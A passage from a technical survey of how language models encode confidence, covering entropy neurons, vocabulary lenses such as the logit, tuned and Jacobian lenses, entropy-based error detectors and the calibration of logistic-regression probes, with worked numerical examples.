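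To find where the output of these neurons goes, Stolfo and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the unembedding. This gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly a step in that direction moves the logits. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values drop almost to zero around the 755th of the 768 directions. The last dozen or so directions form a near-null space, and the six entropy neurons they selected write almost exclusively into it. Such a space is surprising because the model has only 768 dimensions with which to set 50,257 logits. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off activations, may be part of the reason. Of two otherwise identical small Pythia models, the one trained with dropout had the more pronounced near-null space.

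To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through the normalization, Stolfo and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at its average and measured the change in loss, both with the LayerNorm denominator free to change (the total effect) and with it held at its original value (the direct effect). In the worked example, lengthening the invisible part has a total effect of −2.4 on the margin. Its direct effect is zero, because the margin stays at 4 when the denominator is held at 5.

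On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects differed greatly for the entropy neurons but were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The normalization accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2. It accounted for only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, so most of the entropy neurons' effect in those models is not a change of scale.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found the same route in a newer model, Gemma 2 2B. Instead of single neurons, they studied directions found by a sparse autoencoder, which expresses each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Only 0.4% of the directions in one late-layer dictionary were substantially aligned with the near-null space. Removing one pair of these lowered the output entropy, but by much less when the RMSNorm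 denominator was frozen. Other directions in the near-null space had a negligible effect on entropy, so activity there is not enough to show that it regulates confidence.

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to change entropy neurons little. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same ones, with very similar weights. If post-training changes a model's confidence, it probably does so through other parts of the model or by changing how strongly these neurons fire.

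### Token-frequency neurons

Entropy can also change without any change of scale. Stolfo and colleagues identified a second group, token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training text. They worked mainly with Pythia 410M because its training corpus had been released, which let them count the tokens. When this model is less confident, its output tends to be closer to the distribution of token frequencies in that corpus, which is a reasonable guess when a predictor has no better information.

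Their test resembled the one for entropy neurons. They held a neuron's activation constant, restored the component of the logits along the log-frequency direction, and measured how much of the effect on the loss remained. For the five neurons they selected, restoring that component removed a substantial part of the effect.

One of the five moves the output towards the frequency distribution by suppressing common tokens. This seems to work because the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur, so lowering their probability brings the output closer to the true frequencies.

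When the two answers are fixed, this kind of adjustment shifts the threshold. If a neuron adds λ times each token's log-frequency to that token's logit, the margin changes by λ × [ln f(YES) − ln f(NO)], where f is a token's frequency. If YES is ten times as common as NO and λ is 0.5, the margin rises by 1.15 on every question where the neuron is equally active, whatever the premises. In the formula m = s × (e + b), entropy neurons mostly change s, while token-frequency neurons change b.

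### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through the normalization, they should stop working in a model that has none. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation that LayerNorm computes for each token with a fixed average, one normalization block at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. This raised the loss only slightly. For GPT-2 Medium, the loss on held-out web text was 2.76, compared with 2.74 for a copy that was fine-tuned for as long but kept LayerNorm.

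The same three neurons in GPT-2 Medium met the criteria for entropy neurons before and after removing LayerNorm. Fixing any of them at its average activation raised the loss in the original model but made no difference in the model without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning alone weakened their effect but did not eliminate it. The worked example predicts that they have no effect without LayerNorm, because if the denominator is always 5, the margin stays at 4 however long the invisible part is.

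The model without LayerNorm was also more confident than the original. Its average entropy was 2.53, down from 2.86, and its calibration error was 0.034, up from about 0.019. Baroni and colleagues think this change is too large to come from the disabled neurons alone. Without normalization, the attention and MLP blocks also receive inputs that vary more in size, which may disturb the model's confidence in other ways. Some of the change may also come from fine-tuning, because the comparison is with the original model, not the fine-tuned copy.

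Researchers often estimate each component's contribution to a logit by multiplying its output by the unembedding while holding the LayerNorm denominator fixed. In the same experiment, the average error of this shortcut for the attention heads of the original GPT-2 Small was 49% of the average size of the true effect. The error was zero in the model without LayerNorm. The shortcut will attribute almost nothing to an entropy neuron, however much the neuron changes the model's confidence.

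### Norm drift in looped models

In an ordinary transformer, normalization cancels the final vector's overall length, so the length has no further effect. A looped model runs the same stack of layers several times and feeds each pass's final state into the next, so the length carries over. Sharma and Vu show that training may then have no direct way to control the length.

Their argument takes two steps. A normalized readout gives the same logits for a state H and for any positive multiple of it, so the loss is flat along the direction of H. The gradient from that readout therefore contains nothing that would make the state longer or shorter. But the next pass starts from the full, unnormalized state and adds its own update. If the updates tend to point the same way as the state, the state gets longer with every pass. (Losses on later passes do depend on the length indirectly, but this influence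 fades as the state grows.)

Sharma and Vu trained looped models with 44 million and 129 million parameters to make four passes and measured the length of the final state.

| Loss applied after | Readout | Final norm, 44M | Final norm, 129M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last pass | RMSNorm | 5,674 | 5,997 |
| Every pass | RMSNorm | 39,207 | 56,051 |
| Last pass | No normalization | 15 | 24 |
| Every pass | No normalization | 44 | 77 |
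| Every pass | RMSNorm, with a penalty on length | 17 | 22 |

Applying the loss after every pass made the drift worse, presumably because each loss went through the same normalization. The very large norms varied a lot between training runs, but they were always far larger than the norms in models whose readout exposed the norm to the loss or that had a norm penalty.

The extra length barely helped prediction. When Sharma and Vu shrank each token's state back to its length after the first pass, the loss of the models with RMSNorm readouts rose by 0.0005 or less. Decoding these states without normalization, or using their length as a measure of confidence, would therefore make the model appear more certain with each pass without justification. The same risk applies to the continuous thoughts in *Lapras* if the final normalization does not come before the output head.

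Normalizing the readout doesn't remove all the effects of the drift, because the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a vector of length 3 by 18 degrees, but a vector of length 300 by only 0.2 degrees. With RMSNorm readouts and a loss after every pass, the smaller model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss, so lower is better) was 5.58 after one pass and 5.59 after four. With raw readouts, it improved from 5.14 to 4.94. So if the decoded entropy stays the same from pass to pass, the model may have settled on an answer, or its state may have become too long for further passes to change much.

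These models were small, and Sharma and Vu deliberately left out the normalization that looped models such as Ouro apply between passes. That normalization may prevent the drift from starting.

### When scale carries information

A scale difference may be related to whether the model is right, in which case it is not an artifact. If a model shrinks its logits when it is likely to be wrong, the scale carries information about the model's uncertainty, and dividing it out makes the readout worse.

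Stolfo and colleagues capped the activation of the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small at its average. Comparing the model with and without the cap suggested that the neuron slightly raises the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses on confident errors, which they call hedging. In one text, the model wrongly gave high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the active neuron reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B behaves similarly.

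But any flattening of the distribution has this effect, selective or not. Shrinking a margin from 4 to 1.6 raises the loss on a correct answer from 0.02 to 0.18 and lowers the loss on a wrong one from 4.02 to 1.80. This reduces the average loss as long as more than about 7% of answers with a margin of 4 are wrong, even if the model shrinks every margin by the same factor and can't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. The scale carries information about individual answers only if it varies between them in a way that tracks errors.

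The same doubt applies to evidence from the later layers. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, decoded each layer of Phi-2 on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy levelled off by about layer 26, while the calibration error kept rising until about layer 28 and then fell. Adding a small step along one direction in the residual stream also reduced the calibration error without hurting accuracy. This direction isn't confined to the near-null space, so entropy neurons probably don't explain the whole effect, and it does not carry over to Mistral or LLaMA-2. The late layers clearly adjust confidence after the choice is mostly settled, but shrinking every overconfident distribution by the same factor could produce the same fall in calibration error.

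Joshi and colleagues also deleted the smallest 5–15% of the unembedding's singular values, and the calibration error changed only slightly. This is weak evidence against the normalization route, because the deleted directions had little direct effect on the logits and the activation's component along them still counts towards the LayerNorm denominator. In the worked example, the deletion would leave the margin at 1.6.

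Repeated text is the hardest case for reading a small scale as a warning. Stolfo and colleagues showed GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each twice in a row. On the second showing the model could copy from the first, so both its loss and its entropy fell sharply. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When Stolfo and colleagues held the strongest one at its average from the first showing, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model's confidence down where its predictions were unusually good.

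Copying itself seems to trigger the neuron. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Disabling three of them brought the neuron's activation back close to its level on the first showing. Because of this link, *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons regulate copying from the prompt. Lower confidence may still improve calibration, since a model that copies can be badly overconfident when the text departs from the pattern. But treating strong activity in this neuron as a sign of likely error would wrongly suggest that the model makes more errors on repeated text than on fresh text.

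What would settle the matter is a test of whether the scale predicts errors among answers that are otherwise alike. The formula for the logits can be rewritten as

logit = constant × visible share × (token's row · direction of the visible part),

where the visible share is the visible length divided by the total length. The last factor gives a set of direction-only logits, and the share is the scale term. The share can fall because the invisible part grew or because the visible part shrank, so it is worth recording both lengths. The boundary between the parts is also a matter of choice in models whose singular values have no sharp drop, and the result should hold for several cut-offs.

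Rescaling the whole vector to unit length is no substitute for testing the visible share, because it leaves that share unchanged. For example, a vector with parts of 3 and 4 has a share of 0.60 both before and after rescaling. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares probes for various concepts and finds that those trained on unit-length states do about as well as those trained on raw states, while probes given only the length are close to chance. This suggests that overall length carries little information about those concepts, but it doesn't test the visible share.

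Suppose the test covers 400 two-option answers with the same direction-only margin. Half have a share of 0.60, half have a share of 0.24, and 38 of the 400 are wrong.

| Visible share | Answers | Decoded probability | Errors if scale is informative | Errors if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 0.98 | 4 | 19 |
| 0.24 | 200 | 0.83 | 34 | 19 |

If scale is informative, the decoded probabilities are about right in both groups, and the share alone separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.5 if scale is uninformative. Average confidence is 0.91 and average accuracy is 0.905 in both cases, so comparing the averages would not distinguish them. Few answers match exactly in real data, so a researcher can instead fit one model that predicts correctness from the direction-only logits and a second that also uses the share, then check whether the second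 does better on held-out answers.

The other half of the test is to remove the variation in scale by giving every answer the average share, then refit a single temperature. In the example, every answer would then have a probability of about 0.905. If scale was informative, this removes the only information that distinguished the answers; otherwise, it loses nothing and removes a calibration error of about 0.07. Refitting the temperature matters because an ablation can change the average scale and worsen calibration even when the variation between answers was uninformative. GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm may be such a case, since one new temperature might correct much of its overconfidence.

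Repeated and fresh text need separate tests because a small share might be a real warning in fresh text but mean the opposite when the comparison includes repeated passages. A pooled AUROC near 0.5 could hide both effects.

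## Choosing a vocabulary lens and judging its entropy

At an intermediate layer, the entropy depends on both the activation and the lens. The later layers have not run, so every lens needs a stand-in for them, and the stand-in alone can raise or lower the entropy. Three lenses are in common use. In the formulas below, h is the residual-stream vector after the intermediate layer, N is the final normalization and U is the unembedding.

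| Lens | Decoded distribution | Stand-in for the later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | softmax(U N(h)) | None: the lens assumes that they add nothing |
| Tuned lens | softmax(U N(Ah + b)) | A matrix A and a vector b for each layer, trained to match the final output |
| Jacobian lens | softmax(U N(Jh)) | A matrix J for each layer: the average effect of a small change in h on later final-layer states |

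### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), mainly using a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The lens skips the later layers, which isn't guaranteed to work. If a model rotated its vectors at every layer and undid the rotations later, its answers would be the same but the lens would return nonsense. *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen in trained models. A layer that only adds to its input can easily leave the coordinates unchanged, and weight decay favours many small changes over one large one. In GPT-2, the decoded guesses often came close to the final distribution well before the last layer, though the earliest layers sometimes produced gibberish.

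Gibberish has an entropy too, and it varies with scale. Suppose the coordinates match so badly that the logits are effectively random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With V tokens, the softmax total Z is then close to V × exp(σ²/2), and the probability-weighted average logit is close to σ². The entropy formula H = ln Z − E[z] gives

H ≈ ln V − σ²/2,

provided σ is well below √(2 ln V), which is about 4.7 for GPT-2's vocabulary. With σ = 1 the entropy is 10.3 nats, and with σ = 2 it is 8.8. A layer-by-layer plot would show a drop of 1.5 nats, although neither readout contains any information about the next token.

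High entropy, or a low rank for the right token, is just as ambiguous. One test passage for GPT-2 used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it, stopping before the last word. The model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the token ranked poorly under the lens until the last few layers. To copy the word, GPT-2 must have kept the information in a form that the lens could not decode.

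### Common tokens and long rows

A middle layer may decode into real words that have little to do with the prompt. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) gave Phi-2 the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". At middle layers, the logit lens returned much the same words for both, such as "not", "more" and "so". The entropy of such a distribution mostly measures how the model spreads probability over words that would fit almost anywhere.

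Tuomi's remedy is to run two closely matched prompts, subtract one hidden state from the other and multiply the difference by the unembedding. The subtraction cancels whatever the prompts share. From layer 8 on, "hot" minus "cold" gave words like "fried" and "crispy", and the reverse subtraction gave words about pets. The method needs carefully matched pairs. When one prompt began with "The" and the other with "the", the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 fell from rank 3 to rank 12.

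A contrastive projection has no meaningful entropy, because the sign of the difference is arbitrary. If the subtraction gives three tokens the scores 2, 0 and 0, their softmax distribution has an entropy of 0.67 nats. Swapping the prompts changes the scores to −2, 0 and 0, and the entropy to 0.89 nats. The method is meant to show what separates two states, but the tokens it returns can vary between networks. In five networks that differed only in their random initialization and all drew the same distinction, the top ten tokens had an average overlap of just 0.08.

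Tuomi also gives a visibility threshold, which helps to explain how a lens can miss information. Suppose a fraction f of a vector's squared length lies along one token's row of the unembedding, and the rest points in effectively random directions among the d dimensions. If the vector and all the rows have length 1, the aligned token scores about √f. The best of the V chance matches, counting both signs, scores about √(2 ln(2V) × (1 − f)/d). Setting the two equal gives the threshold:

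f* = 2 ln(2V) / (d + 2 ln(2V)).

For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions and 50,257 tokens, the threshold is 2.9% of the squared length. A component with 2% could not be told apart from chance matches, even if the later layers relied on it for the answer. Averaging the differences from four matched baselines lowers the threshold to about 0.7%, because the length of the random remainder shrinks with the square root of the number of baselines. Comparing only the candidate answers also lowers it, since far fewer tokens can then match by chance.

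The lengths of the unembedding's rows also matter. A token's logit is the length of its row times the length of the normalized vector times the cosine of the angle between them. If two tokens have the same cosine but one row is 1.5 times as long, a logit of 4 for the shorter row means a logit of 6 for the longer one, which makes the token with the longer row 7.4 times as probable. The model's real predictions depend on row length in this way, so the effect is not an error at the last layer. At an earlier layer, where the angles are less reliable, a long row can make a chance match look like a confident guess.

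In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) remove this effect from their scores by giving every row the same length, so that only its direction counts. They do this to rank phrases such as "black hole" alongside single tokens, because their method for building phrase vectors does not preserve a meaningful length. This works for ranking, but to compute an entropy from direction-only scores, the researcher would still have to choose a scale.

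### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to deal with mismatched coordinates. For each layer, they trained an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. They measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) under p, where p is the final distribution and q is the decoded one.

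This target determines what the entropy can mean. If the map could represent any function, the best q for a given activation would be the average of all the final distributions that follow from it. The entropy of an average splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of q = average entropy of p + average divergence of p from q.

If a group of logic questions has identical activations at some layer and position, but the model ends up giving YES a probability of 0.9 on half of them and 0.1 on the other half, the ideal tuned lens returns 0.5 for all of them. This prediction has 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.47 bits come from the final layer's own uncertainty and 0.53 from uncertainty about which of the two probabilities the later layers will produce. The second part can be large just because attention has not yet moved information from the relevant words elsewhere in the prompt to that position.

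Now suppose the model's final layer assigns YES a probability of 0.9 on every question in the group, but only half of the conclusions are valid. The ideal tuned lens also returns 0.9, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so it reproduces the final layer's overconfidence. Training a tuned lens thus resembles fitting a temperature to each layer, except that the target is the model's final confidence instead of the right answers.

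Better alignment has not made the entropy more useful for predicting errors. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained random forests to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using inputs from every layer that included the entropy and the rank and negative log-probability of the token the model produced. Tuned lenses existed for three of the models, all Llama models, and each was tested on two question sets. The logit lens gave AUROCs of 0.767 to 0.847, and the tuned lens scored 0.001 to 0.028 lower in all six comparisons.

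The classifier may be part of the explanation. A random forest splits each input at a threshold, so it uses only the order of the values. If the tuned lens changes the entropies at a layer but not the order of the questions, the forest splits the questions the same way. A calibration test or a comparison between layers could have favoured the tuned lens.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in 2026. A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. For a given layer, the lens averages, across many prompts, the Jacobians from the activation at one position to the final-layer states at that position and every later one. Its top-ranked tokens are those the activation tends to promote across contexts, either immediately or a little later in the text.

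*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the activations follow a multivariate normal distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction of the later states. With other distributions, the two can differ a lot. For example, the function h³ has slope 3h². If h is standard normal, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If h is only ever +1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. In Qwen3-8B, both this difference and the error from treating a curved function as straight shrink towards the last layers, which the paper offers as an explanation for the lens's failures in early layers.

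Several features of the formula affect the entropy without any change in what the model knows:

- Opposite effects cancel. If a feature such as "this premise contains a negation" pushes towards YES in some prompts and towards NO in others, its average effect is near zero, however decisive it is in each prompt.
- Words due at different times compete. If the model is certain to write "event" next and "horizon" after that, an even split between them has an entropy of 1 bit, with no uncertainty about either.
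- The best linear prediction includes a constant term, and the lens leaves it out. This can favour some tokens over others at every position.
- The normalization comes after the multiplication by J. An activation with a tiny average effect on the output is stretched to the same length as one with a huge effect, and can look just as confident.

Yan and colleagues found that most of the measured influence comes from a small share of position pairs. Many of these pair a position with itself or a close neighbour, while others involve a few positions that influence many others or are influenced by them. Keeping only the 10–20% of positions with the most influence made the lens better at identifying the intermediate concepts in a chain of reasoning. Changing which positions are averaged over could therefore also change the entropy of the lens's readout.

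The ranking is safer than the entropy because, as Gong and colleagues point out, it does not depend on the scale that the final normalization sets.

### Entropy as a count of candidates

In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) decode every layer with the logit lens and track how entropy changes from one layer to the next. They interpret a rise as expansion, in which the model adds candidates for the next token, and a fall as pruning. To check this, they define the candidates as the smallest set of tokens that together hold 60% of the probability. In four Llama and Gemma models, changes in entropy had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in the number of candidates. Neighbouring layers also shared many of their candidates.

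But the entropy and the number of candidates come from the same softmax, so changing the scale of the logits changes both. The ten-option item used earlier, with one logit at 5 and nine at 0, shows how large these changes can be.

| Temperature | Highest probability | Entropy (nats) | Options needed to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.62 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 2.18 | 6 |

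Only the temperature changes in the table, yet reading down it looks like expansion and reading up it looks like pruning. High overlap between layers doesn't rule out a pure change of scale, because rescaling always keeps the smaller set of candidates inside the larger one, apart from ties.

Ali and colleagues also tried Rényi entropies, which give more weight than the usual entropy either to rare tokens or to the most probable ones. These entropies could still be used by a simple classifier to identify whether a model was writing a poem, a scientific piece or a chat log, with an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99. But Rényi entropies describe the same distribution, so they respond to scale too. The study reports no scale-matched control, which would fit a temperature to each layer before taking differences. It also reports no rank-based control, which would count how many of the top ten tokens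 are new at each layer and so would be unaffected by changes of scale.

As an intervention, Ali and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions while skipping the layers with the largest rises in entropy, the layers with the largest falls, or random layers. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In most of the Gemma models, skipping the layers with the largest rises also did more damage than skipping those with the largest falls, but the reverse was true in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B.

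These layers clearly matter, though perhaps not because they add candidates, since skipping a layer removes everything it writes. The Llama profiles start at low entropy and then climb to a long plateau, so the largest rise probably tends to come early, where the model may be doing work that all later layers need. Random skipping doesn't control for depth, so skipping neighbouring layers with smaller rises would be a fairer comparison.

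### The "latent entropy reservoir"

*Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo et al., 2026) makes a bolder claim about middle layers in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. In some recent models of this kind, sampling at a higher temperature no longer improves the chance of finding a correct answer in several attempts. The final layer is nearly certain at most steps, typically putting over 90% of the probability on one token. Decoded middle layers have much higher entropy, and the paper calls them a "latent entropy reservoir", where the model has not yet committed to one line of reasoning.

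This comparison reads out the final layer differently from the intermediate layers. The final state passes through the final normalization before the output head, but by default the intermediate states go straight to the head. Their logits therefore depend on the raw length of the state and lack the normalization's learned scaling of each coordinate. When Tan and colleagues normalized the intermediate states too, those layers put more of their probability on the final layer's top tokens, so at least some of the contrast between the layers depends on the readout. A fair comparison would normalize every layer and then match the scales.

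Another problem is that much of the reservoir's entropy is spread over tokens that the model is not about to write. Tan and colleagues found that early layers give almost no probability to the final layer's top candidates, and that this share rises gradually with depth. When they sampled from the middle layers without restricting the choice to those candidates, most of the outputs ran until they hit the length limit.

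With that restriction, the middle layers did help a little. The decoding method takes the final layer's eight most probable tokens, adds up their probabilities over the last few layers and picks the combination with the highest entropy. It samples from this mixture more often when the final layer's distribution is more uncertain. Averaged over five models, accuracy on a single attempt rose by 0.61 percentage points, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by 1.03 points.

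An ordinary temperature increase had not achieved this in the newer models, which suggests that the middle layers usefully reorder the candidates. The missing control is a flattened version of the final layer's own distribution, limited to the same eight tokens, matched in entropy and used at the same steps. If this control worked equally well, the gain would come from better-targeted randomness, not from the middle layers.

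The shape of the entropy curve is also weak evidence of whether a model was trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-2's decoded distributions sharpened with depth without any such training, while the entropy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, falls early, fluctuates and rises again at the last layer.

### Entropy as an error detector

How well an entropy measure tracks the number of answers a model is considering can differ from how well it predicts the model's errors. Asked to name a month with 31 days, a model that knows all seven and splits its probability evenly among them has an entropy of 1.95 nats and is never wrong. A model with a firm misconception can have an entropy near zero and be wrong every time. A researcher would need prompts with known numbers of acceptable answers to validate entropy as a count of candidates, but only answers labelled right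 or wrong to validate it as an error detector.

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results for error detection. At each layer, the method applies the logit lens separately to the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, and computes the entropy of each resulting distribution. A small neural network uses the entropies from all layers to predict whether an answer is a hallucination, meaning a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. Across three models and four question sets, each with up to 10,000 balanced examples, the AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. The best earlier detector in the comparison scored between 0.74 and 0.84.

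Much of this comes from combining layers. The residual-stream entropy at the single best layer had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.86. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the gain came merely from having more inputs. Giving a linear classifier three copies of the residual-stream entropies made no real difference, but adding the attention and MLP entropies raised its average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88.

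A constant difference in scale between layers is less of a problem for this detector than for *Entropy-Lens*, because the detector compares different answers at the same layer. Scale can still distort the comparison, for example when entropy neurons are more active on some answers than on others. Yang and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 throughout and ran no rank-based control.

The separate attention and MLP readouts also need careful interpretation, because normalization hides how strong each contribution is. Yang and colleagues treat these distributions as preferences of an isolated component rather than predictions of the next token.

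The detector also predicts something different from a model's own errors. Yang and colleagues feed each answer to the model as text and record the entropies as the model processes it. For two of the question sets, HaluEval and SQuAD2, the labels come with the data, so an answer labeled "hallucinated" may not be one the model would have given. In Gemma-2-9B, the best single layers on these two sets were layers 1 and 2 of 42, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75. The logit lens rarely decodes a sensible prediction so early, so the entropy at those layers may reflect the wording of the supplied answers more than uncertainty about the facts.

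Two other studies predict whether a model's own answer is right. Using only the entropy profile, Ali and colleagues reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.74 on multiple-choice questions with a Llama and a Gemma model. Liu and colleagues gave their classifier both the entropies and the rank of the chosen token at each layer. The most important inputs were the entropy and the negative log-probability at the final layer, but classifiers that used only the earlier layers did better than classifiers that used only the final one. The middle layers therefore seem to add useful information, but because the classifier received ranks and entropies together, we can't tell which of them provides it.

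### When right and wrong answers settle

*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) seems at first to contradict these detectors. Kim and colleagues used tuned lenses to track five models' predictions across layers on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets, and treated wrong answers as the uncertain ones. They applied the softmax only to the answer labels, such as A to D, which keeps common words out of the distribution. On average, the probability of the model's eventual answer jumped at about the same layers whether that answer was right or wrong. They conclude that uncertainty has little effect on how a model processes a question, and that simple methods may not detect it.

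That conclusion is about timing. After the jump, the average probability stayed consistently lower for wrong answers, and an error detector can use that gap. A tuned lens would show such a gap whenever the final layer has one, because it is trained to match the final distribution.

Kim and colleagues also measured prediction depth, the layer from which the top-ranked answer no longer changes. A change of scale cannot alter it, so of the four layerwise readings discussed here, this is the only one with a rank-based measure of its own. Wrong answers tended to settle later. The correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 81 of the 85 combinations of model and dataset, but it was below 0.3 in about two thirds of them. (These counts come from the study's table of results. Its text gives slightly different shares, 97% positive and 80% below 0.3.)

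A weak but widespread correlation is consistent with both sides. Late settling is a poor guide to any single answer, but a classifier that combines many weak signals could still benefit from it. Prediction depth also depends on the lens, because a poorly aligned lens could make an answer appear to settle later than it does.

### What speaks for each lens

The logit lens needs no training, so it cannot pick up confidence from a training target. It skips the computation in the remaining layers, so it works best in the later layers, where little computation is left. Its rankings of a few candidate answers are more trustworthy than its entropy over the full vocabulary. The results of Liu and colleagues give no reason to prefer a tuned lens for predicting errors.

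The tuned lens is instead suited to measuring how much of the final output a linear readout can already predict at a given layer. It makes layers easier to compare because they all share one target, but it requires a separate map for every layer of every model. Liu and colleagues had no tuned lenses for their Gemma and Qwen models, and Kim and colleagues had to train new ones for two Mistral models. Getting calibrated probabilities of being right still requires fitting them to labelled answers.

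The Jacobian lens is the best of the three for finding concepts that a model uses to reach an answer but does not output. In one example from Gong and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B completes a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. At layer 24, the lens ranks "black" eighth, although the answer is "event horizon" and the prompt never mentions a black hole. Their extension of the lens to whole phrases builds a vector for each concept, and swapping one concept's vector for another's changed the models' answers in the expected direction. This is better evidence that the model uses the concept than any entropy value. But because the lens mixes present and future words, its entropy is a poor measure of uncertainty about the next word.

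For the yes/no logic questions, a researcher can largely avoid choosing a lens by using each one to decode only the margin between YES and NO, then computing the margin's AUROC at every layer. Multiplying all the margins at a layer by the same positive factor, or adding a constant bias toward one answer, doesn't change the AUROC. If the lenses disagree, the layer may still hold the information in a direction that none of them decodes well, and the researcher can look for it by training a probe on labelled examples.

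## Training a confidence probe and judging its scores

A lens takes the scale of its logits from the model's own unembedding, but a probe learns its scale from labelled examples. The most common kind, a logistic-regression probe, turns an activation h into a probability in one step:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

The direction of the weight vector w determines how the probe ranks examples. The vector's length multiplies every score, so it sets the scale, and the constant b sets the threshold. Training fits all three at once, but the labels may constrain the direction much more than the length.

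### Why the weights grow

Logistic regression minimises the average of −ln p(right label). If the training data are linearly separable, some w and b put every positive example above the threshold and every negative example below it. Multiplying that w and b by any number greater than 1 moves every probability closer to its label and lowers the loss, so no finite w and b minimise it.

In the table below, b is zero. At length 1, a training example scores 1 on the correct side of the threshold, and a new example scores 0.5 on the wrong side.

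| Length of w | Training example: p(right label) | Training loss | New example: p(wrong label) | Loss on new example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.92 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.993 | 5.01 |

The order of the examples is the same in every row, and so is the AUROC. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when the classes are separable, the direction of w converges, very slowly, to the one that leaves the widest gap between them. The length of w grows without limit, so late training mostly adds confidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this split between direction and scale as essential to understanding what the optimizer learns.

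Probes easily end up in this situation, because activations have thousands of coordinates and labelled sets are often small. With no more examples than coordinates, a probe can nearly always separate the training set, even if the labels are random. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analysed normally distributed inputs with noisy labels. At one noise level, the data stayed separable up to about 2.4 examples per coordinate, or nearly 10,000 examples for 4,096 coordinates. Below that point, only about half of the cases that the unregularized classifier rated at 0.75 were positive.

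More data reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that unregularized logistic regression is overconfident even when the model has the right form and there are more examples than dimensions. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to the ratio of dimensions to examples.

### What sets the confidence in practice

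Most researchers add a penalty on the squared length of w, called L2 regularization. As the penalty grows, overconfidence turns into underconfidence. Clarté and colleagues compared tuning the penalty for the lowest error rate with tuning it for the lowest loss on validation data. The two methods gave almost the same test error but different calibration. Tuning for loss usually produced less overconfidence, though not when the data were both plentiful and noisy.

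Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, measured how penalty strength affects probes for eight image models, most of them built for pathology slides. Koyun refitted the probes on three datasets at five penalty strengths spanning a factor of 10,000 and compared the resulting model rankings with those at the default strength. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.82 for rankings by AUROC and 0.02 for rankings by calibration error. Which model looked best calibrated therefore depended almost entirely on the penalty strength.

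The effect of a given penalty setting depends on the scale of the activations. If every coordinate were ten times as large, weights one tenth as large would give the same scores with a hundredth of the penalty. Standardizing the features, so that each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, can therefore make a probe more or less confident. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) standardizes the features for one of its three models but not the other two. That may be the best choice for each model, but it makes raw probabilities harder to compare across models.

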